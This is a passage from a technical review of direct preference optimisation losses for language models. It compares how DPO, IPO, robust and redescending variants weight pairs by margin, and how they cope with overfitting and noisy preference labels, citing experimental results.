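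Preference datasets often have one label for each pair, so the observed preference for the chosen response is 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 0.8 that looks like certainty in a small sample. If response A is preferred with probability 0.8, three independent labels would all favour A about half the time. The best logistic margin for such a pair is 1.39, but with one label DPO pushes the margin towards plus infinity 80 per cent of the time and towards minus infinity otherwise.

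This applies when the model can fit each pair separately. If two pairs are so similar that the model cannot change the margin of one without changing the other, opposite labels on them act much like two labels on one pair, and the margins again balance at a finite value. The danger is therefore greatest for large models and for pairs unlike any others in the dataset.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the reward that DPO implicitly maximises. They write a general objective that averages a function Ψ of the preference probability p and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reference model. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to choosing the log-odds as Ψ. The log-odds have no upper limit, so as p approaches 1 the reward overwhelms any fixed KL penalty. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model has the same flaw in theory, but in practice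 the reward model underfits, partly because its developers regularise it, and its rewards stay finite. DPO loses that protection by skipping the reward model, though early stopping can replace some of it.

IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1. On sampled pairs, this gives a squared loss with a target of ρ = 1/(2β), which corresponds to a margin of 1/2. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (x − 1)², which puts the target at ρ = 1/β, so a given β in their form is equivalent to half that β in the original. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one wins every comparison, the original form of IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 at all three values.

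Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a bandit, a toy problem with no prompts and three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset held one comparison of each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. The policy was a softmax over three trainable numbers. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 9, and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. With DPO, the policy ended with all its probability on A at every β they tried. Raising β in IPO kept the policy closer to the reference policy.

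The paper reports a second run in which DPO drove the probability of C, a response that had never won, to zero, again at every β, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on β. This case matters more for language models, because most responses appear in a dataset once or not at all. However, the dataset printed for the run contains only two opposite comparisons of A and B. The parameter for C cancels out of both log-ratios, so neither loss would give it any gradient. The reported behaviour would require C to lose at least once, so the printed dataset is probably a misprint.

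The bandit shows which policy DPO converges towards, but training approaches that policy faster than it would with plain gradient descent. Raising ρ to 5 requires a margin of 5β. By the one-pair formula, this takes t ≈ 150 at β = 1 and t ≈ 5 × 10^21 at β = 10. With β = 10, 18,000 plain gradient steps at that learning rate would not reach this margin. Adam enlarges the steps when gradients are small, which makes it feasible to approach the deterministic policy. With plain gradient descent, a high β would still keep the policy near the reference model for any realistic length of training, even though β does not affect the policy that training eventually converges to.

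Tang and colleagues repeated the bandit experiment with their wider set of losses. The results matched their classification of the positive tails, as losses under which the margin keeps growing were more likely to end in a deterministic policy.

### Two corrections for a known error rate

*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that estimate 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels are noisy, whether people or language models do the labelling. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares two ways to build this error rate into the loss. The gradient weights of the two losses differ by a constant, but the losses lead to very different margins.

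Let ε, below 1/2, be the probability that a label is flipped, and let ℓ(x) = log(1 + e^(−x)) be the DPO loss. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to Mitchell, uses label smoothing: it treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε. Its loss is (1 − ε) ℓ(x) + ε ℓ(−x), and its weight is

w(x) = (1 − ε) σ(−x) − ε σ(x) = σ(−x) − ε,

because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. This weight is zero at x = log((1 − ε)/ε) and reversed beyond it. The loss is a sum of two convex functions, so that margin is its only minimum.

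Chowdhury and colleagues object that cDPO is biased: averaged over random flips, it does not equal the DPO loss on clean labels. Their own loss, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the flipped term and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) ℓ(x) − ε ℓ(−x)] / (1 − 2ε).

Since ℓ(−x) = ℓ(x) + x, this simplifies to ℓ(x) − εx/(1 − 2ε), which is the DPO loss minus a straight line. The weight is

w(x) = σ(−x) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

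The gradient weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so its positive tail is constant and the loss decreases without bound as the margin grows. The tail classification's rule that a convex loss must have a vanishing or reversed positive tail does not apply here, because it holds only for losses that stay above zero.

With ε = 0.1 the best cDPO margin is log 9 ≈ 2.20, and the rDPO weight never drops below 0.125.

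| | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at x = −10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.125 |
| Weight at x = 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| Weight at x = 2.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Weight at x = 10 | 0.00005 | −0.10 | 0.125 |
| Margin at t = 1,000, one pair with one label | 6.9 | 2.2 | 127 |

The rDPO loss is unbiased, although the last row seems to contradict this. Suppose the true preference always favours A, and a pair receives many labels, a tenth of them flipped. The net push on the margin under rDPO is 0.9 w(x) − 0.1 w(−x), which equals σ(−x), the DPO weight on clean labels. The constant cancels the push from the flipped labels. Under cDPO the net push is σ(−x) − 0.18, and the margin settles at about 1.52. Plain DPO on the same labels would settle at 2.20. The cDPO margin is lower because cDPO corrects for noise that the opposing labels already reflect.

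When each pair has only one label, the constant has no opposing labels on that pair to cancel. The correction then works only on average over different pairs, and it fails when the model can fit each pair separately. The variance of the loss shows the same weakness. Chowdhury and colleagues derive this variance for the loss without the 1/(1 − 2ε) factor, and it equals ε(1 − ε)x², where x is the margin. They bound it by assuming that the model's scores are bounded, which the loss does not enforce.

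Their theory also assumes a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d parameters, apart from the normalising constant. The error of the learned policy then scales as √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) for n pairs, which is informative when the pairs far outnumber the parameters. When fine-tuning a whole language model, the parameters far outnumber the pairs. Even so, rDPO held up better under label noise than DPO and cDPO did in experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Training may end long before linear growth does damage, and Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tuning ε by cross-validation, which would tend to reject a value that makes the margins grow without limit. Judging by the gradient weight, rDPO should have trouble mainly in long training on pairs labelled only once.

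At high error rates, rDPO's gradient weight depends only weakly on the margin. With ε = 0.4, the upper end of the range in *ROPO*, the weight falls only from 3 at very negative margins to 2 at very positive ones.

### Training without the weight

The "unlikelihood" baseline that Rafailov and colleagues tested when they introduced DPO is an extreme case. It directly maximises log π_θ(y_w) and minimises log π_θ(y_l). Its loss is −ρ up to a constant, so the weight on a pair stays the same however large the margin becomes. The margin of a single pair then grows in proportion to the number of steps.

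The resulting model produced nonsense when asked to summarise Reddit posts. Both samples that Rafailov and colleagues print begin with a few relevant words and then repeat "when" dozens of times. They dropped the baseline from their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its responses were generally meaningless, but kept it in their sentiment experiments, where the model only had to continue a film review in a positive tone. They attribute the failure to minimising the rejected response's likelihood without constraint.

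The evidence is limited to two printed samples, with no measurements at different learning rates or stopping points. It is consistent with the growth rates, since the margin reaches 1,000 under a constant weight in the time it takes to reach 6.9 under the logistic weight, and a model with log-probabilities that far from the reference model's retains little of the original language model. The ablation cannot show how quickly a weight has to vanish, because it compares the logistic weight only with one that never vanishes.

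### Losses that stop at a chosen margin

Several recent methods return to the hinge loss and cut the gradient off altogether. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO's margin M is the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Its gradient weight is σ(β(γ − M)), where γ is a target margin. M need not be zero at the start of training, so a pair can begin on either side of the target.

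As β grows, the weight falls more steeply around M = γ. With γ = 0.4 and β = 10, it is 0.73 at M = 0.3 and 0.27 at M = 0.5. In the limit, the weight is 1 for margins below γ and 0 for margins above it, as in the hinge loss that RePO uses. The SimPO gradient is also multiplied by β, so it matches the RePO gradient in this limit only after division by β. Wu and colleagues note that Adam normalises such a factor away.

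The RePO paper reports results for Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a baseline. SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10. With RePO, Llama won 51.1 per cent of its comparisons and Gemma won 66.6 per cent, similar to SimPO's best results. Between steps 200 and 400, the share of pairs past the cut-off rose from 48 to 58 per cent, so more than half the data had stopped contributing by then, without visibly harming the results.

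Varying γ between 0 and 1 gives more direct evidence about overfitting. The average margin on the training pairs rose with γ throughout this range, but performance on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell. The experiment does not entirely isolate the effect of large positive margins, because a higher γ also brings in pairs that a lower one would have excluded from the start.

The hinge weight is constant below the cut-off γ, so a pair just short of the target margin counts as much as a badly misordered one. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a second version, RePO++, which restores the logistic weight below the cut-off and keeps the weight at zero above it.

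Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, soften the edge instead. Let Δ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, again without a reference model. The part of their loss that compares the two responses is

max(0, m_h − Δ) · σ(−κ(Δ − m_s)),

with a hard margin m_h = 1.5, a soft margin m_s = 1.0 and a steepness κ = 2.5. The first factor is a hinge, and the second is a sigmoid that turns it down as Δ passes the soft margin. Writing s for the sigmoid factor and differentiating gives the weight below the hard margin:

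w(Δ) = s [1 + κ(m_h − Δ)(1 − s)].

The weight is about 1.19 at Δ = 0, peaks at 1.23 near Δ = 0.33, and falls to 0.81 at the soft margin and 0.22 just below the hard margin. At the hard margin it drops to zero. An ordinary hinge weight drops from 1 to 0 in one jump, so the soft margin removes most of the discontinuity. It also makes the loss slightly non-convex, since the weight rises before it falls. At very negative Δ the weight tends to 1.

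A pair past the hard margin still updates the model, because SLIME has two other terms. One raises the probability of the chosen response, and the other penalises very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected response. Afanasyev and Iov trained Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 63,000 examples, and report better results than DPO and SimPO on two instruction-following benchmarks. The comparison changed all three terms at once, so it does not show that the cut-off alone caused the gain.

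Mohri and Zhong classify IPO and SLiC as losses that enforce a margin. If a loss sets one fixed target for all pairs, the model must reach that margin even between two near-synonyms, which it can do only by exaggerating a trivial difference. The outputs of Mohri and Zhong's own loss, whose margin depends on meaning, won 58.5 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. The hinge and squared losses bound every margin at 1 and also require every margin to reach 1, although these are separate design choices.

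### How far the weight falls in real runs

*Gradient-Gated DPO* directly measures how saturated ordinary DPO runs become, which is hard to tell from the growth formulas. The study covers four models on two datasets. At each checkpoint, it averages βσ(−x), the full coefficient on the gradient, over all held-out pairs. Training used batches of 4 and a learning rate of 5 × 10^(−7). The table shows how far the average coefficient fell over the first 4,500 training examples, or roughly 1,100 updates.

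| Model | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 43.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen-0.5B | 46.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 16.2% | 21.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 3.7% | 5.0% |

From the initial weight of 0.5, the largest of these falls leaves an average of 0.16 and the smallest leaves 0.48. If all pairs had the same margin, it would be about 1.6 in the first case and less than 0.1 in the second. None of the averages is near the far tail, where the logarithmic law applies.

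The small models saturated much faster than the large ones, but size does not fully explain the difference, because the two 7-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of about four. Saturation depends on how far the policy has moved. On Anthropic-HH, DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected responses by an average of 26.35 in Pythia-410M but only 0.88 in LLaMA-7B. The loss also matters. In Pythia-410M, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses widened by 14.45 under DPO and by 8.48 under IPO, as one would expect given that IPO has a finite target.

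An average weight can also hide saturation. Logistic weights at opposite margins add up to 1, so a batch with half its pairs at +5 and half at −5 has an average weight of 0.5, the same as for an untrained model. The policy orders many held-out pairs wrongly, and the rising weights of those pairs offset the falling weights of the others. The model fits training pairs directly, so they are probably more saturated than these figures suggest.

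*Gradient-Gated DPO* proposes multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the response becomes improbable. When the factor was based on the response's average token probability, the gradient coefficient for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH fell by 24.8 per cent instead of 43.5 per cent. Gating slowed the fall in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where there was little saturation to prevent and a version based on the least probable tokens increased the fall from 5.0 to 14.3 per cent. Part of the improvement is arithmetic, because the gated coefficient depends on a margin in which the rejected response's drop in probability counts for less, so it would be higher than the DPO coefficient even for an identical policy.

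## Large negative margins, stalled learning and wrong labels

The gradient weight depends only on the margin x, so two pairs with a margin of −10 get the same weight even if one is labelled correctly and the other is not. If the annotator picked the better response, the policy has moved a long way in the wrong direction and needs a strong push back. But if the annotator picked the worse one, the policy has moved the right way, and a strong push would undo what it has learned.

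The two cases also arise in the same way. Every pair starts with a margin of zero, and a small step on one pair alone cannot lower its margin while the weight is positive. A pair's margin becomes very negative only because of steps on other pairs. In a dataset that mostly favours detailed answers, training will lower the margin of a pair whose chosen response is a correct one-word reply just as easily as that of a pair in which the annotator clicked the wrong button.

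### Recovery from a negative margin

The one-pair equation dx/dt = w(x) also describes recovery. The time a pair needs to climb from −X to 0 is

t = ∫ dx / w(x), taken from −X to 0.

The time equals X + 1 − e^(−X) under the logistic loss and ½ log(1 + X) under the squared loss. Under the exponential loss it equals 1 − e^(−X), so no pair takes more than one unit of time. For the Savage loss, 1/w(x) is (e^(−x) + 3 + 3e^x + e^(2x))/2. The first term dominates at very negative margins, so the time grows like e^X/2.

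| Loss | From −2 | From −5 | From −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Squared, truncated quadratic | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Hinge | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 6.0 | 11 |
| Savage | 7.7 | 83 | 11,000 |

Rescaling every loss to have the same weight at zero margin changes the last column to 1 for the exponential loss, 2.4 for the squared, 5.5 for the logistic, 10 for the hinge and about 2,800 for the Savage loss. The logistic loss is then faster than the hinge loss, but the Savage loss is still hundreds of times slower than either.

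The exponential figure is unrealistic in practice because it assumes infinitely small steps. The exponential weight at a margin of −10 is about 22,000, so with a step worth 0.01 units of time, the first update would raise the margin by 220, far outside the range where the linear approximation holds.

The other pairs that made the margin negative will usually keep lowering it. Suppose they lower x at a constant rate p, so that dx/dt = w(x) − p. The exponential and squared weights grow as x falls until they match any p, and the margin settles. The logistic and hinge weights can hold the pair only if p is below 1. The Savage weight never exceeds 0.30, and a pair can fall too far to recover. With p = 0.1, a pair that starts at zero rises to a margin of about 1.05 and stays there, but a pair that has slipped below about −2.8 keeps falling, because its weight is already less than p and shrinks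 further as the margin falls. Under a redescending loss, whether a pair is learned is therefore determined early in training and seldom changes later.

### Rankings inherited from the reference model

Learning can also stall at a positive margin while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 100 nats (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability). At β = 0.1, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once x reaches 10, where the logistic weight is 0.00005. Reaching that point takes about 22,000 units of time by the one-pair formula. Hinge and squared losses stop at x = 1, or ρ = 1/β, so at β = 0.1 they never correct a gap of more than 10 nats. The original form of IPO stops at half that margin.

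Part of this is intended. Chen and colleagues derive the policy that DPO would reach with perfect optimisation and the true preference shares. If a share α of annotators prefers the chosen response, and the reference model favours the rejected one by c nats, then

log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] = −c + (1/β) log[α/(1 − α)].

With c = 100 and β = 0.1, the ranking changes only if the log-odds of the preference exceed 10, which requires more than about 22,000 annotators in agreement for every one who dissents. If the preference is weaker than that, the optimal solution to the DPO objective leaves the ranking wrong.

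However, most of the failure is of a different kind. For four public models, Chen and colleagues computed the ideal policy's ranking accuracy on a validation set with several annotators per pair and compared it with each model's actual accuracy.

| Model | Actual accuracy | Ideal accuracy, median over β |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% |
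| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% |

Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raises the actual figures only to 53 or 54 per cent. The last two models were trained with reinforcement learning rather than DPO and rank responses no better, so the logistic weight cannot be the whole explanation.

The same researchers tracked individual pairs through DPO training in GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, with three random seeds each. Before the validation loss began to rise, training mostly widened the margins of pairs the model already ranked correctly, which is why the Pythia run had corrected so few misranked pairs by then. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after overfitting began. The hardest pairs to correct had much longer responses than the easy ones, as expected if length creates the large reference gaps.

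One remedy is to shrink the reference term. Write the margin as

x = β (log[π_θ(y_w)/π_θ(y_l)] + λc),

where λ = 1 gives DPO and λ = 0 removes the reference model. The policy then starts at x = −(1 − λ)βc and ranks the pair correctly at x = λβc. The distance between those points is βc whatever λ is, but they lie on different parts of the weight curve. For the 100-nat gap, DPO has to climb from 0 to 10, which takes about 22,000 units of time. Without the reference model it climbs from −10 to 0, which takes 11.

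Chen and colleagues trained Pythia with nine values of λ between 0 and 2 and found that a weight that corrects more rankings does not automatically produce better text. While the policy stayed close to the reference model, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer. As the policy moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. In ordinary DPO training, the two measures diverged while the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.

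In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho reaches a similar diagnosis using a hinge loss with no target margin, max(0, −x). Its weight is 1 when x is negative and 0 when x is positive, so on a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly, the policy only has to do slightly better than the reference model. When λ is large, almost all learning comes from pairs the reference model already ranked correctly. Cho adds that original DPO would barely learn at the start either. This is wrong, because the logistic weight at a margin of zero is 1/2 on every pair.

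Two methods from 2026 target the same pairs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the problem as premature satisfaction, in which the weight on a pair fades before the policy ranks it correctly. It proposes a hybrid loss for cases where the reference model favours the rejected response. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the DPO weight unchanged and adds a second term, which penalises the reference model's most likely answer to each prompt, generated in advance. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, so whether it applies depends on the policy's ranking and not on x.

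### Giving up on the worst pairs

If DPO spends its largest weights on pairs that it rarely corrects, one can argue that it should spend less on them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, start from the focal loss used in computer vision, which multiplies the logistic loss by a factor that emphasises hard examples. They reverse the emphasis. Let p = σ(x) be the probability that the implicit reward model gives to the observed preference. Their loss is

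f(x) = −p^γ log p,

with γ = 0.05. The derivative of p is p(1 − p), so the product rule gives

w(x) = σ(x)^γ σ(−x) [1 + γ log σ(x)].

At large positive margins the first and last factors are close to 1, which leaves the DPO weight. At very negative margins log σ(x) is close to x, so the weight is about e^(γx)(1 + γx). It falls to zero at x = −1/γ = −20, becomes negative below that, reaches a minimum of about −0.135 near x = −40, and then rises back towards zero. The loss therefore peaks at x = −20, and below that point a more negative margin gives a lower loss. This is harmless at the settings Liu and colleagues used for Mistral, because with β = 0.01 a margin of −20 would require ρ = −2,000.

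They also tested the opposite emphasis, multiplying the DPO loss by 1 − p. Differentiating −(1 − p) log p gives a gradient weight of σ(−x)[σ(−x) − σ(x) log σ(x)]. The table shows each of the three weights as a multiple of its value at x = 0.

| Margin | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Emphasis on incorrect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.00 | 0.65 | 2.36 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
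| 2 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

At γ = 0.05, FocalPO's weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2 and hardly differs from DPO's on pairs with positive margins. FocalPO differs from DPO mainly in giving less weight to pairs with large negative margins. The formula therefore supports a weaker description than that of Liu and colleagues, who say FocalPO gives the highest weight to pairs with margins near zero and shifts attention to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

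The models learned from public datasets of comparisons judged by other models. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use a GPT-4 model as judge, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.2 | 53.7 | 54.7 |
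| Llama-3-Instruct-8B, Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-Base-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-Base-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 20.6 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-Base-7B, Arena-Hard | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.1 |

FocalPO beats DPO in every row, but most of the differences are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance alone, and Arena-Hard has fewer prompts, at 500. The length-controlled gain of 6.5 points for Llama is the only one that stands out. It is hard to attribute to the weight, because at β = 0.01 a pair needs a ρ of −100 to reach a margin of −1, and even there the FocalPO weight is 1.37 times its starting value and the DPO weight 1.46 times.

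In the direct comparison, the variant that emphasises incorrect pairs did worse than DPO, and the one that emphasises correct pairs did better. The variants differ in more than which pairs they emphasise, because the exponent in the first is 20 times as large as in the second. The first variant's weight still levels off at large negative margins, only slightly above DPO's, and differs from DPO's mainly in how quickly it falls at positive margins. The experiment therefore does not test a weight that keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative.

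### Redescending losses and flipped labels

Down-weighting is better justified when the labels are wrong. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) measure how a small share of flipped labels changes the learned parameters. They use the influence function, which is the derivative of those parameters with respect to the share of flipped pairs, taken at zero. They prove that the part of this derivative that depends on the flipped pairs is proportional to the average loss gradient on those pairs, evaluated at the parameters that clean data would give. In this report's notation, the gradient on each pair is −β w(x) ∇ρ.

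They call an objective redescending if this influence goes to zero as x goes to minus infinity, where the model's probability that the label is correct also goes to zero. If the gradients of the log-probabilities stay bounded, a weight that goes to zero in this limit is enough to make the objective redescending.

Their Theorem 3 states that DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO all lack the property. This agrees with the weights of the first four, whose losses are convex in x and so cannot redescend. In the negative tail, the cDPO weight tends to 1 − ε and the rDPO weight to (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

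The verdict on Dr. DPO, a variant that aims to protect against the worst plausible distribution of noise, is doubtful. Its objective is −β′ log of the average of σ(x)^(1/β′) over the pairs, where β′ is a second coefficient. Differentiating with respect to the margin of one pair gives a weight proportional to

σ(x)^(1/β′) σ(−x),

divided by that same average. If one pair's margin falls while the others stay where they are, the average hardly changes and the weight goes to zero. It approaches a non-zero constant only if all the pairs fall together. With a small share of flipped pairs, Dr. DPO should therefore count as redescending.

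Fujisawa and colleagues' own loss, Hölder-DPO, replaces the KL divergence that DPO implicitly minimises with a family of divergences that are less sensitive to outliers. The version they adopt minimises

−(1 + γ) E[σ(x)^γ] + γ ∫ σ(x)^(1+γ),

where the expectation runs over the dataset and the integral over all possible pairs. Only the first term depends on the labels, so a flipped pair acts through its derivative alone, which gives an influence proportional to σ(x)^γ σ(−x). Compared with DPO, the new factor is σ(x)^γ, which falls like e^(γx) at very negative margins.

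Training cannot evaluate the integral, so the implemented loss replaces it with an average over the same dataset. Each pair then contributes −(1 + γ)σ(x)^γ + γσ(x)^(1+γ), and the weight that training actually applies is

w(x) = γ(1 + γ) σ(x)^γ σ(−x)².

This weight still redescends, but it decays twice as fast at large positive margins. At γ = 1 the formula is 2σ(x)σ(−x)², which is the Savage weight, and the loss is the Savage loss minus 1. Fujisawa and colleagues present Hölder-DPO as the first alignment loss with a provable redescending property. The proof is new, but the γ = 1 case was among the losses that Tang and colleagues had introduced to preference optimisation a year earlier.

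At γ = 2, the default, the weight is 6σ(x)²σ(−x)², which takes the same value at x and −x. A pair on its own would need about 40 million units of time to return from −10 to zero. An even weight also means that f(x) + f(−x) is constant, and losses with that property have a separate defence against noise. If every label flips with probability ε, the expected loss on a pair is

(1 − ε) f(x) + ε f(−x) = (1 − 2ε) f(x) + a constant,

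so noisy and clean labels have the same minimum. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) extends the argument to flip rates that differ between the two labels. Symmetry does not require a vanishing tail. The unhinged loss, 1 − x, is also symmetric, yet its weight is the same at every margin, like that of the unlikelihood baseline whose output degenerated into repetition. The good results of Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 could therefore come from the symmetry, the redescending tail or both.

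In the most controlled test of Hölder-DPO, GPT2-large learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, and the researchers dropped those with nearly equal scores, which left 10,000 clean pairs for training. They then flipped 10 to 40 per cent of the labels and repeated every setting ten times. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose.

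Varying γ at 40 per cent flips amounts to a comparison of negative tails.

| γ | Average reward | Estimated share of flips | Share of flagged pairs that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Savage) | 0.898 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.956 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The Savage loss performed worst, and most of the gain came between γ = 1 and γ = 2. The weight's tail at positive margins is about the same throughout, so its faster decay at negative margins is the likely cause, although its peak also moves to the right as γ increases.

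In experiments on larger models, Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the data.

| | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The two losses whose weights vanish on a single very negative pair came first and second on both models.

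The flagged pairs in the earlier table come from an estimate of the share of correct pairs, which is a by-product of the method. After training, each pair has a probability σ(x). The estimator rescales these probabilities to sum to one, then divides the average of their γ-th powers by the sum of their (1 + γ)-th powers. If the model gave every correct pair a probability of 1 and every flipped pair 0, this ratio would be exactly the share of correct pairs. The method treats the remaining share as flipped and flags that many pairs, starting with the least probable. It needs no clean validation data, but it assumes that a well-trained model gives almost no probability to any flipped pair. A correctly labelled pair that is an exception to the usual pattern would also look like a flipped one.

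Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25 per cent of the labels in the original Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue were bad, with no added noise. In many of the flagged pairs, both responses supplied information in reply to a harmful prompt, so neither should have been preferred. Training with DPO on the remaining pairs produced better answers than training with Hölder-DPO on all of them. A redescending weight was more useful for finding the bad pairs than for the final training run, where it also down-weights hard pairs with correct labels.

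Another limit is that the property is asymptotic, so a redescending loss ignores flipped labels only when the rest of the data push them to large negative margins. Suppose a dataset contains many interchangeable pairs and a fifth of their labels are flipped. Training with the Savage loss then settles at a margin of log 4 ≈ 1.39 on the correct labels and −1.39 on the flipped ones. The weight at −1.39 is 0.256, slightly more than the 0.25 at which training began.

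### A separate reliability for each pair

The losses so far apply one curve to every pair. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October, estimate how far to trust each label. Let q be the probability that a label transmits the true preference instead of its opposite. The probability of the observed label is then qσ(x) + (1 − q)σ(−x), and minus its logarithm has the gradient weight

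w(x) = (2q − 1) σ(x) σ(−x) / [qσ(x) + (1 − q)σ(−x)].

At q = 1 this is the DPO weight. At q = 1/2 it is zero, because the label carries no information. At q = 0 it is −σ(x), which is equivalent to training on the pair with its label reversed.

Setting q = 1 − ε for every pair in the formula makes the loss the exact negative log-likelihood for labels that flip with probability ε. At very negative margins, the weight is then close to (1 − 2ε)e^x/ε, so it falls towards zero. With ε = 0.1, the weight is 0.4 at x = 0, peaks at 0.5 near x = −1.1 and is below 0.0004 at x = −10. The weights in cDPO and rDPO don't fall towards zero, because cDPO minimises an upper bound on the exact loss and rDPO corrects the DPO loss only on average.

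Luo and colleagues fit the individual q values by alternating two steps. They choose q for each pair with the policy fixed, under a penalty on −log q, then train the policy with q fixed. The penalty keeps q at exactly 1 for any pair whose margin is positive or only mildly negative. Its slope falls to zero as q shrinks, so the penalty for a full reversal is finite. They divide each margin by a robust estimate of the spread of margins across the dataset. Without this scaling, more and more pairs would look suspicious as all margins grow during training.

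The experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons with three seeds at each flip rate. A separate reward model compared the outputs with those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50 per cent win rate means equal quality. PLC-DPO, a rival method, mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label.

| | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
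|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, true rate given | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, true rate given | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

DPO lost 15 points as the share of flipped labels rose to 30 per cent, while the reliability-weighted version lost none. cDPO did worse than plain DPO even though it was given the flip rate.

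The method diagnosed individual pairs much less accurately than these scores suggest. It flagged about 30 per cent of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13 per cent of the correct ones. At best, half of the flagged pairs had been flipped, and at the lowest flip rate only about a quarter had. Luo and colleagues therefore used a setting that reduces the weight of suspicious pairs without reversing them. The improvement at zero added flips may reflect bad labels already in UltraFeedback or, as Liu and colleagues argue, giving less weight to contradicted pairs may help even when their labels are right.

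Precision also depended on timing, because the weights rely on the policy's margins. It rose from 17–42 per cent after one epoch (one pass through the data) to 24–50 per cent after two. Waiting much longer is risky, because a model that can fit every pair separately will eventually give wrongly labelled pairs positive margins, and no function of x can find them after that.

In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider a single weight per pair too coarse, because a rejected response can contain sound reasoning steps and a chosen one can contain a false claim. They derive an ideal weight for each token that decreases exponentially with the noise rate times the size of the token's gradient. Both quantities are hard to obtain, so they estimate the weight from the rank of the token's probability within the batch.

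### Weights that grow with the error

The argument for pushing harder on the worst pairs comes from work on classifiers. In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues study models that have to score positive examples above negative ones. They start with the problem that, under a redescending loss, a model can have many badly misordered pairs and still receive almost no gradient to correct them, which they call a bad region.

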